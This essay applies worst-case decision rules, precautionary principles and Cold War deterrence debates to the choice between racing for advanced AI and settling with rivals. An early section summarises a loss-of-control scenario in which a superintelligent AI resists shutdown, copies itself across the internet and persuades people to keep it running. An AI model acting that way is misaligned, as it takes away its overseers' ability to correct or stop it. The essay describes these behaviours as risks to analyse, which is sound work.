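# When racing for advanced AI and settling with rivals could both end in catastrophe: what worst-case decision rules can and cannot decide

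## Racing, settling and the rules that look at the worst case

Worst-case decision rules are used to choose between options when the outcome depends on facts the chooser cannot learn in time, and nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to those facts. Under the simplest rule, maximin, the chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have since developed less strict versions that use some probabilities.

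These rules are hard to apply to AI strategy. In a much simplified picture, a state with a leading AI industry can either race, developing advanced AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival, or settle, agreeing with the rival to restrain development and share the benefits. Racing may end with an AI system that nobody controls, and settling may end with a rival that cheated and won. Both outcomes are about as bad as any, so advice to avoid the worst case can count against both options. Critics of environmental precaution make a similar complaint.

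### How each option fails

The worst case of racing is loss of control, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen without malice on the system's part. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so developers learn little about why it behaves well. In new conditions it might act on a goal nobody wanted. A system far cleverer than its makers would also have a reason to prevent them from shutting it down, because it would fail at almost any goal if it stopped running. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. A race makes this more likely by pushing developers to cut corners on safety.

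The worst case of settling is that the rival secretly breaks the agreement and gains lasting dominance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence. If the United States stops while China continues, the United States falls behind, so each state has a reason to keep going even if both would prefer a mutual halt. The paper disputes this conclusion, using game theory to show that a pause can serve a state's own interest if the state considers losing control harmful enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which both states do best by cooperating, but if one defects, the other does better to defect too.

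Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. The firms share a risk of disaster, which grows as the most advanced system gets further ahead of safety work. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results for firms might also apply to the United States and China.

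### Probabilities nobody can measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer who covers thousands of houses deals in risk. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

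Loss of control belongs on the uncertain side, because there is no population of superintelligent systems in which to count the ones that escaped control. Katzke and Futerman assume a 10% chance that their imaginary state loses control. Roussel and colleagues assume 15% for a state that races. They explain the choice in a footnote, which cites median forecasts of human extinction of around 5%, the finding that between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% likelihood of disasters on a comparable scale, and earlier surveys that gave 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Those figures come from different questions, and 15% falls somewhere among them. Roussel and colleagues concede that the studies face "significant model uncertainty".

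The probability of betrayal is no easier to estimate. It depends on what another government will choose to do, partly in response to its guesses about what this one will do. Arms inspectors could count missiles, but AI capability, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is much harder to measure, and assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

Although the term "Knightian uncertainty" comes from his book, Knight did not think that uncertainty always calls for different conduct. When someone faces a single decision on its own merits, he wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it. He doubted that an intelligent person would treat many decisions as isolated in this way, and named one exception, a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. The choice between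 racing and settling looks a lot like that exception. Knight's argument therefore gives some support to Bayesians, who would pick a best guess for each probability and act on it.

The best-known challenge to the Bayesian view is a two-urn example associated with Daniel Ellsberg. In the version in *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018), half the balls in one urn are black and half are white, while the other urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can justify this, because avoiding a bet on black there implies that black has less than an even chance, and avoiding a bet on white implies that it has more. A Bayesian has to call this pattern irrational, while defenders of worst-case rules see it as a sensible response to thin evidence.

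### One decision in numbers

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To compare the rules, suppose racing has a utility of 100 if the state keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control, and settling has a utility of 90 if the rival complies and 0 if it betrays the settlement. There are four possible states of the world, depending on whether racing would make the state lose control and whether the rival would betray a settlement.

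| | Control kept, rival complies | Control kept, rival betrays | Control lost, rival complies | Control lost, rival betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The columns describe what would happen if the state chose the relevant option. A state that settles never finds out whether racing would have gone wrong.

Let m be the probability of loss of control and b the probability of betrayal. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, which gives 100(1 − m) for racing and 90(1 − b) for settling. These values don't change if the two dangers tend to occur together, because each option depends on only one of them. At m = 0.20 and b = 0.15, racing scores 80 and settling scores 76.5.

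A state that trusts those two probabilities races. But the two options are equally good when m = 0.10 + 0.9b, which is 0.235 when b = 0.15. Raising m from 0.20 to 0.24 would therefore make settling the better choice, and no survey of AI researchers is precise enough to distinguish those two values.

A settlement might be worth as much as 90 because a guaranteed share of great abundance may be worth nearly as much as all of it. If advanced AI multiplies a country's wealth many times over, the next doubling matters less than the first. Rendall and colleagues mention that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, citing Eric Drexler among others, though they also cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's argument that AI cannot end scarcity. Some goods also do not become more plentiful as wealth grows. Only one country can be the leading power, and a government that cares mostly about that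 would value a settlement well below 90.

The two zeros are more contentious. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefit of winning safely, while a state that loses a safe race never falls below zero on their scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage, so betrayal might not mean total ruin. Anyone persuaded by either point should score the worst outcome of racing below the worst outcome of settling, and maximin then favours settling. The example keeps the two equal because that case is harder to decide, and equal scores are right for someone who regards permanent subjection as no better than extinction. The example also leaves out some of what Rendall and colleagues fear from a race, such as coming second or starting a war.

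### The rules

Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities. Racing and settling both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. The values of 100 and 90 don't affect the ranking, and neither would solid evidence that one catastrophe was a thousand times more likely than the other.

Gentler rules start from what a chooser does believe. A prior is one complete assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world, here four numbers that add up to 1. A chooser who cannot defend a single prior can work with a set of priors, which contains all the probability assignments the chooser treats as reasonable. Another name for it is an ambiguity set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave an axiomatic foundation to one rule for such a chooser: score each option by its lowest expected utility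 over the set, and pick the highest score. In symbols,

V(f) = min { EUₚ(f) : p ∈ C }

where f is an option, C is the set of priors, and EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of f when the prior p supplies the probabilities. This is maxmin expected utility. It accounts for the urns easily. If the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, then a bet of one unit on black scores 0.3 and so does a bet on white, while either bet on the known urn scores 0.5.

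Now suppose a government's advisers agree that b is 0.15 but split over m, with one camp at 0.20 and the other at 0.30. Racing has an expected utility of 80 or 70, depending on the camp, and settling has 76.5 either way. The lowest figures are 70 and 76.5, so maxmin expected utility picks settling. (Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also admits every mixture of the two camps' priors, but no mixture takes racing below 70.)

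The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Racing has higher expected utility under one camp's prior and settling does under the other's, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most of these are familiar: the person can compare any two options, the comparisons do not run in circles, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The two new conditions are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion captures the appeal of hedging. Suppose one bet pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, and another pays the reverse. Someone indifferent between the bets should find a half-and-half mixture at least as good, since it is worth one half in either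 state. Certainty-independence weakens a standard axiom, under which mixing two options with any third option in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good in every state, because any other might hedge one of the two and not the other. They prove that preferences meet the conditions exactly when the person ranks options by lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The theorem establishes the form of the rule but does not help a government decide which priors to put in the set.

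Maxmin expected utility can compare any two options, but it violates the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two options should not depend on what they yield in states where both yield the same thing. Hill explains that the unanimity rule keeps this principle but drops the requirement that every pair of options be comparable. Few people dispute the rankings that unanimity does give, but people disagree about what to do when it gives none.

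Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, see the two rules as complementary and show that a single set of priors can support both. They reserve unanimity for choices a decision maker can convince others are right. Because she eventually has to choose something, she also needs maxmin expected utility, which covers choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. On this view, the government with the divided advisers could defend settling even if it could not convince the optimists that settling is right.

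The rules are connected by a condition they call caution, which says that if an uncertain option can't be shown to be at least as good as a safe one, the safe one counts as at least as good. They admit that this is extreme. With no information about the states, an option worth 1 in every state except one, where it is worth slightly less than 0, loses to a guaranteed 0. In that case the set contains every possible prior, and maxmin expected utility reduces to maximin. Racing and settling would both score 0 again, because one prior makes loss of control certain and another makes betrayal certain.

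### Three things people call indeterminate

People who say that worst-case reasoning is "indeterminate" about racing and settling may mean any of three quite different things.

One is a tie, where two options receive exactly the same score, as racing and settling do under maximin in the running example. Any improvement to one option's worst case, however small, would break this tie. If some precaution made loss of control worth 1 instead of 0, for example, racing would have the better worst case and maximin would pick it.

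Incomparability is harder to resolve than equality. If two options are equal, any improvement to one makes it the better choice. If they are incomparable, neither ranks above the other, yet they are not equal, so a small improvement may not decide between them. In the example of the divided advisers, if the prize for a successful race rises from 100 to 101, racing has an expected utility of 80.8 for the optimistic camp and 70.7 for the pessimistic camp. Settling's 76.5 still lies between these values, so the unanimity rule still gives no ranking. The prize would have to exceed about 109.3 before the pessimistic camp preferred racing.

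Only the unanimity rule can leave options incomparable. Maxmin expected utility gives each option a single number, so it always ranks one option above another or ties them. Anyone who says it cannot compare racing with settling has confused it with the unanimity rule.

Maxmin expected utility can give a definite answer that flips when the set of priors changes. In Hill's urn example, someone who admits every possible chance of drawing black from the unknown urn gives a bet on black there a score of 0, which is worse than the same bet on an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones. If they narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the score becomes 0.4, far better than 1 in 100, even though the balls have not changed. The choice between racing and settling can flip in the same way.

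Hill doubts that evidence alone fixes the right set of priors. Among people with the same utilities who follow this rule, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when the first person's set of priors contains the second's. A wide set may therefore reflect poor evidence or a cautious temperament, and choices alone do not reveal which. Two governments could read the same studies of AI risk, adopt different sets, and disagree about racing even though they agree on the facts.

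## Environmental regulation: how precaution came to forbid every option

Environmental lawyers and philosophers worked out the objection that a precaution against one danger can create another. In the 1980s, governments began writing the precautionary principle, usually summed up as "better safe than sorry", into treaties. The principle grew out of a regulatory failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators had often waited for proof that a substance was harmful, as with asbestos and lung disease, and that the proof came too late to prevent severe damage. But it was much less clear what the principle required when the precaution itself brought on a new danger.

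### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It bars states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against that damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone could comply without taking any precautions, so long as they did not give scientific uncertainty as the excuse.

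In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible and scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Whoever wants to go ahead with the activity bears the burden of proof.

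Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to the weak version of the precautionary principle. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk need only pass a minimal test of scientific plausibility. He argues that, on this reading, the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

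One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause over 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Although precaution seems to favour the tighter limit, the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people off local water systems and onto private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

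The expense itself might also cause deaths, since costly regulation makes people poorer and richer people tend to be healthier. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, and one of the most careful studies put it at $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, or about 13 on the careful study's figure. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these numbers, and his argument doesn't depend on them, because a rule against any option that might cause a death would exclude both limits.

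Other precautions also create risks of their own. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps them from getting good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

Sunstein argues that precaution often seems to give clear advice because people consider only some of the dangers. Vivid risks distract them from dull ones, and losses bother them more than gains they never received. The same applies to AI. Someone who thinks only about loss of control will take "be careful" to mean "settle", while someone who thinks only about a rival cheating will take it to mean "race".

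Regulating arsenic is easier than choosing between racing and settling, though. Once regulators stop looking for an option without risk, they can estimate how many deaths each option would cause, argue about the estimates and choose the option with the fewest. Nobody has comparable estimates for loss of control and betrayal.

### When the remedy may be a catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson concentrated on catastrophes. His "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), which Turner and Hartzell summarise, argues that every version of the principle has three parts: a damage condition, which specifies which harms matter; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy, which can be anything from more research to a ban. In the Rio version, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the knowledge may fall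 short of full certainty, and the remedy is any cost-effective measure.

Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic damage with the weakest knowledge condition, under which a mere possibility is enough. He compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, and a possibility that terrible outweighs any drawback of believing. The classic reply is that there are many possible gods. God might punish people who believe out of self-interest and reward those who follow the evidence, in which case Pascal's precaution would damn them. Manson made the same reply to the catastrophe principle, arguing that any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe in the long run.

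Racing and settling fit this pattern closely, because the precautionary principle forbids each one and prescribes the other as the remedy. It forbids racing because racing could lead to loss of control, and it forbids settling because the rival could betray the agreement.

Pascal's case is different because the god who punishes prudent believers is a philosopher's invention, and even a modest demand for evidence rules him out. Betrayal is much harder to dismiss, since governments have cheated on arms agreements before. A knowledge condition would therefore have to be very strict to remove either danger. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases that people wanted it for. If the condition is relaxed so that people can act on very little knowledge of how a harm comes about, they will also know very little about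 which precaution would prevent it.

### Gardiner's conditions

The most prominent repair is Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), which keeps maximin but restricts it to special circumstances, most of them taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner begins with a simple choice, quoted in Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot. Option B either pays $50 or gets the chooser a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Maximin picks B, and most people would agree, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

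Gardiner's principle applies maximin when the following conditions hold:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the floor that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic, so that far-fetched disasters don't count.

He thought climate change was a good candidate because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable. Sunstein disagrees about the cost because strictly following maximin would mean spending a great deal at once, with much higher energy prices and more poverty.

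The choice between racing and settling meets the condition on probabilities about as well as any real choice does. It also meets the condition on unacceptable outcomes whichever option a government rejects, because racing may end in loss of control and settling may end in betrayal. So the second condition can't help the government choose.

Of Gardiner's conditions, the one that fails is that a government must care little about gains above the floor. In the running example, both options have a floor of 0, and everything a government might hope for lies above that. A government may care little about the difference between a successful settlement, worth 90, and a successful race, worth 100, but this doesn't meet the condition because settling doesn't guarantee 90. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gardiner's conditions make sense only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable,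 and permanent domination by a rival is not.

If inspectors could make betrayal impossible, the worst outcome of settling would rise to 90, while racing could still end at 0. A government that settled would give up at most 10. All the conditions of Gardiner's principle would then hold, and the government could apply it to choose settling without using any probabilities. If engineers could guarantee control, the worst outcome of racing would be 100, and the same principle would favor racing.

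This makes a lot depend on the word "realistic", because dismissing a threat raises the floor exactly as much as eliminating it. People who regard loss of control as science fiction will give racing a floor of 100. Those who are sure the rival would never dare to cheat will give settling a floor of 90. Suppose a government ignores any outcome less likely than one in a thousand. The floor of settling is then 90 if the government puts the probability of betrayal just under one in a thousand, and 0 if it puts it just over. Sunstein also notes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already know something about its probability, which was supposed to be unavailable.

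Gardiner's principle at least avoids the paralysis of the strong version, because it doesn't apply where its conditions fail, and a government is then free to decide on other grounds. Some critics doubt that any single rule could do what he wanted. *There is no core to precaution* sketches a few precautionary practices in navigational systems and argues that together they match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does.

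### Sunstein's second look at the worst case

Sunstein calls part of his 2024 essay a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. He considers four objections to maximin, starting with the weakest, and is more sympathetic to the rule than his criticism of precaution might suggest.

The weakest objection is that maximin is trivial, because nobody needs a principle to recommend avoiding a catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Real precautions do require sacrifices, so anyone who wants to use maximin in practice has to defend it where people care a good deal about what they give up. AI is one of his examples, because eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

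Sunstein rejects the next two objections. Some economists complained that Rawls's choosers would have to be infinitely averse to risk, since anyone else would accept a slightly lower floor in return for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this assumes the choosers have probabilities to work with, and Rawls stipulates that they don't. Other economists deny that people ever face choices without probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein grants that people's choices imply probabilities, but says the same is true of his two Labradors, and that this doesn't show that dogs or people have good grounds for those numbers.

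The reply works well against Friedman but less well against a careful Bayesian, who can admit that the evidence doesn't support any particular probability and still insist that a person who must act needs to assign one.

The objection he takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually set some bounds, for example that a catastrophe has a probability between 1% and 5%. If a government trusted those bounds for loss of control, racing would have an expected utility of at least 95 in the running example. Settling can never have an expected utility above 90, so racing would be the better choice however untrustworthy the rival was. With bounds of 2% and 30%, which he mentions for climate change and pandemics, the expected utility of racing could be anywhere from 70 to 98, and the risk of betrayal matters again. He doubts that anyone can supply such figures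 for AI. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis a Bayesian could say.

When the probabilities really are missing, he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Maximin picks the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but very little sense if the difference is trivial and 15 is far better than 10. A chooser can work this out without probabilities but needs to know how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as their order.

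The questions do little to help a government choose between racing and settling. The worst cases are equally bad, and avoiding one means losing protection against the other. But Sunstein has another suggestion that fits this situation. When two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, he recommends choosing that one. Ranking options by their best outcomes is called maximax. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but if $10 million is no great loss, the regulator should look at the $2 billion instead.

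Racing is the maximax choice, by 100 to 90. But his wording requires an immeasurably better outcome, and 100 is not that much better than 90. The suggestion clearly favours racing only for a government that cares mostly about supremacy, and the decision does not depend on evidence about AI safety or the rival's honesty.

The suggestion is also much more attractive when the downsides are small. Someone who can lose only pocket money can reasonably focus on the prize. When either option could destroy everything a government cares about, the odds of reaching the prize matter enormously, and maximax, like maximin, ignores them. Racing would still score 100 under maximax, the value of its best case, even if it were almost certain to end in loss of control.

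Sunstein concludes that in the hardest cases no simple rule is enough and people have to use judgment. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people end up taking too many precautions, "well, so be it". That is easy to accept when excessive precaution costs only money. He warns in his abstract that eliminating a worst case may create uncertain risks, but where he discusses AI he counts only the benefits people would give up. A settlement that ends in betrayal would do more harm than the loss of those benefits, and his 2002 argument is the better guide on this point.

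### Is precaution incoherent?

A government might consider which catastrophe is more likely, as well as how bad each would be. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that even then precaution fails as a decision rule, because it contradicts other reasonable principles of choice. Boyer-Kassem sets out this argument and tries to refute it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

Peterson looked for a version of precaution so weak that all its supporters would have to accept it. The resulting rule applies when two acts could each lead to a fatal outcome, the outcomes are equally bad, and neither has a negligible probability. If one act is sufficiently more likely to end fatally, the chooser should prefer the other. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a closely related rule for nuclear weapons. If racing carries a 20% chance of loss of control and settling carries a 15% chance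 of betrayal, the rule picks settling, provided that five percentage points count as "sufficiently" more, whereas expected utility picked racing.

Peterson then proved that no chooser can satisfy this rule together with three other conditions. The first two are standard. The chooser must rank all the acts consistently and never prefer an act that is no better in any state. The third, an Archimedean condition that Peterson introduced, requires the chooser to trade ordinary benefits against the risk of catastrophe at some rate, so that if probability shifts from a very good outcome to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. Peterson concluded that the precautionary rule is the condition to give up.

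Boyer-Kassem objects that the theorem assumes the chooser can list the possible outcomes, whereas some defenders of precaution think it matters most when nobody can. Few people foresaw, for instance, that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete the ozone layer. He also thinks the Archimedean condition begs the question, because people who believe in precaution hold that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a fatal outcome.

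His remaining objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely way each act could be fatal. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two possible repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one repair kills the team in a single scenario that has a 20% chance, and the other kills them in eight different scenarios with about a 5% chance each. The second repair is twice as dangerous, at 40% in total, but someone following Peterson's rule would choose it because the rule compares 20% with 5%.

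The most recent paper in this dispute, Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), mostly sides with Peterson. He proves a similar result for choosers who cannot rank every pair of options or compare the likelihood of every pair of events. His version of the rule uses the total likelihood of the catastrophic outcome, so it would choose the safer repair at the plant. He also greatly weakens the Archimedean condition, which now requires only that, among acts with the same possible outcomes, there be at least one case where the act sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable.

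The two principles contradict each other because one never permits the more dangerous act and the other permits it at least once. A strict believer in precaution therefore cannot make a single exception, however large the benefit. I would not call this a proof that precaution is irrational, since people can reasonably disagree about whether such strictness is worthwhile.

Stewart suggests a compromise that applies the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The chooser first discards any option that is not best under at least one prior in the set, and then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. For the government with the divided advisers, both options pass the first step, since each camp favours a different one, and the second step selects settling. With only two options, the compromise always agrees with maxmin expected utility. The option with the higher minimum expected utility must beat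 the other under the prior that is worst for the other, so the first step cannot remove it.

### Precaution for AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this first on the precautionary principle. They regard it as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, though they acknowledge that courts and scholars dispute this. Their second basis is the right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that governments must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if those threats never result in deaths, and endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. Druzin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI.

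They answer the charge that precaution is paralysing by citing Sunstein's own *Laws of Fear* (2005), which accepts precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which no probabilities can be assigned. But the downsides of precaution they consider are lost innovation, growth and competitive advantage. They say the rivalry between American and Chinese developers makes the danger worse, and they argue that states have a duty to cooperate. They don't discuss what happens to a state that complies while its rival secretly doesn't, or what form regulation should take.

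A duty binding every state would prevent betrayal if every state obeyed it, but it is uncertain whether they would. A government that feared domination by a rival could use the same legal argument to claim that its duty to protect its people's lives required it to race. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them. That standard would require supporters of a settlement to prove that the rival will comply, and they can't.

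In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh doubts that precaution would lead politicians to ban dangerous AI. She is responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI, including a ban. She takes from Johanna Thoma the problem of deciding how many choices to judge at once. The precautionary principle permits each slightly better system, because it adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but forbids the whole series, because the combined risk may be large. Suppose each release has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the principle applies above 1%. The principle then permits every release, even though fifty releases carry a combined risk of about 9.5%.

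The principle does not specify which way to count, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short view, given how governments have handled climate change. She weighs a ban against what people would forgo, such as medical uses and better public services, and does not consider whether a ban could itself cause a catastrophe. But the counting problem applies to settlements too. A rival might have only a 0.2% chance of cheating successfully in any given month, which looks negligible, but the chance of it succeeding at least once would reach about 9.5% in a little over four years. A government will think racing is safer if it judges racing one release at a time and settling as a permanent commitment, and will prefer to settle if it does the reverse.

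## Nuclear deterrence or disarmament: choosing between two disasters

During the Cold War, philosophers debated a choice much like the one between racing and settling. A superpower could keep its nuclear weapons and risk nuclear war, or give them up and risk domination by its rival. Gregory Kavka analyzed this choice using decision theory in "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980). He thought deterrence was less likely to end in disaster than unilateral disarmament, but that the disaster would be worse. In his view, neither expected utility nor maximin suited such a choice.

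### Kavka's rule

To see the trouble with expected utility, let w be the probability of nuclear war if the superpower keeps its weapons, and d the probability of domination if it gives them up. Leave aside for now any chance of domination under deterrence or of war under disarmament. Deterrence then has the higher expected utility only if

d / w > (loss from nuclear war) / (loss from domination)

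where each loss is measured from peace with independence. Suppose domination is five times as likely as war. Deterrence comes out ahead if war is three times as bad as domination, and behind if it is ten times as bad. Someone who knows only that d is larger than w, and that war is worse than domination, can't tell which way the inequality goes.

Maximin favors disarmament because its worst case, domination, is less bad than nuclear war, the worst case under deterrence. But it would do so even if deterrence had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to war and disarmament were nearly certain to lead to domination.

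Kavka's replacement, the disaster avoidance principle, uses only the order of the probabilities. McMahan (1986) quotes it in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* before disputing it. It applies "when choosing between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty" and says that "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Uncertainty is two-dimensional when the chooser has no reliable figures for the utilities or the probabilities but is confident about the order of each. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* also suggests that the rational response to a catastrophic risk may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, can only compare likelihoods, or can do neither.

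Kavka's rule can apply to the choice between nuclear deterrence and disarmament because it covers disasters that are not equally bad, whereas the precautionary rule in Peterson's theorem covers only equally bad ones. Most of the objections to Kavka's rule start from its coverage of unequal disasters.

He judged nuclear war under deterrence less likely than Soviet domination under American disarmament. He concluded that deterrence minimised the probability of disaster, and that a utilitarian, who counts the good and harm done to everyone, could therefore permit it even though it risked the worse outcome.

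That left a moral objection, since deterrence threatens to kill millions of innocent people. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka imagines a nation that would be wrong to retaliate after an attack but can prevent the attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. He argues that forming the intention can be right, because if it works nobody ever acts on it. The argument assumes that utilitarian considerations should prevail when enough is at stake, at least if acting on them prevents a disaster involving grave injustice and carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Kavka admits that someone must still show that deterrence does more good than harm. His defense of deterrence relies on the disaster avoidance principle to show this.

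### Fifteen to one

In *Immoral Risks*, Douglas Lackey (1985) restates an argument against nuclear deterrence that he first made in 1982. He estimated that the two-sided nuclear war that might develop under deterrence would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. If lives are what matter, deterrence is better only if the two-sided war is less than one-fifteenth as likely as the one-sided attack. Lackey didn't believe that it was, and condemned deterrence on utilitarian grounds.

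His test is the inequality above with 15 on the right-hand side. Suppose, with invented figures, that deterrence carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 150 million people, and disarmament a 10% chance of an attack that kills 10 million. Kavka's rule picks deterrence because 2% is less than 10%, even though expected deaths are 3 million under deterrence and 1 million under disarmament. The rule would give the same answer if the war killed a billion people, because it compares only the probabilities of the disasters and ignores how many people each would kill.

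Lackey's lesser disaster is a nuclear attack, though, while Kavka's is domination, which is harder to measure in lives. Kavka responded to Lackey in "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" (1983), and Lackey answered him and another critic, Russell Hardin, in "Disarmament Revisited" (1983).

Kavka did accept one limit on his rule. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Kavka grants that if nuclear war is very likely even under deterrence, avoiding disaster is "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster small matters far more. This concession is sensible, but it is hard to apply under two-dimensional uncertainty. A 60% chance of war is still lower than an 80% chance of domination, so someone who knows only which risk is larger can't tell whether war is very likely. To use the rule safely, a government needs at least a rough idea of how large the risks are.

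Hellman applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to the failure of deterrence and thinks that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. A government could use them to judge whether the danger of war is high or tiny, which is what Kavka's limit requires. They would be less help with Lackey's test, which depends on whether one probability is fifteen times another, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred can easily give the wrong answer.

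### Does anyone know the order?

McMahan disputed that people can rank the probabilities at all. Either policy can lead to either disaster, so the comparison involves four probabilities, and Kavka's assumption covers only two of them. In the following invented case, the disasters are mutually exclusive, and Kavka's assumption holds but his conclusion fails.

| | Deterrence | Disarmament |
|---|---|---|
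| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.5% |
| Domination | 4% | 8% |
| Either disaster | 9% | 8.5% |

War under deterrence could be less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka supposed, and disarmament could still be slightly less likely to end in disaster. McMahan points out that to rule out such cases, Kavka also has to assume that war under disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

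McMahan finds that doubtful. A disarmed United States couldn't launch a first strike or fire a missile by accident, and it would give the Soviets far fewer targets. Meanwhile, the strongest supporters of deterrence kept warning that small weaknesses in the American position might let the Soviets coerce a surrender. McMahan also questions the assumption that Kavka did make. False alarms were common, both sides were building weapons suited to a first strike, and deterrence encouraged other countries to acquire bombs. Soviet nuclear blackmail, on the other hand, might provoke the United States to rearm, and the Soviets would then have to control a large and hostile country.

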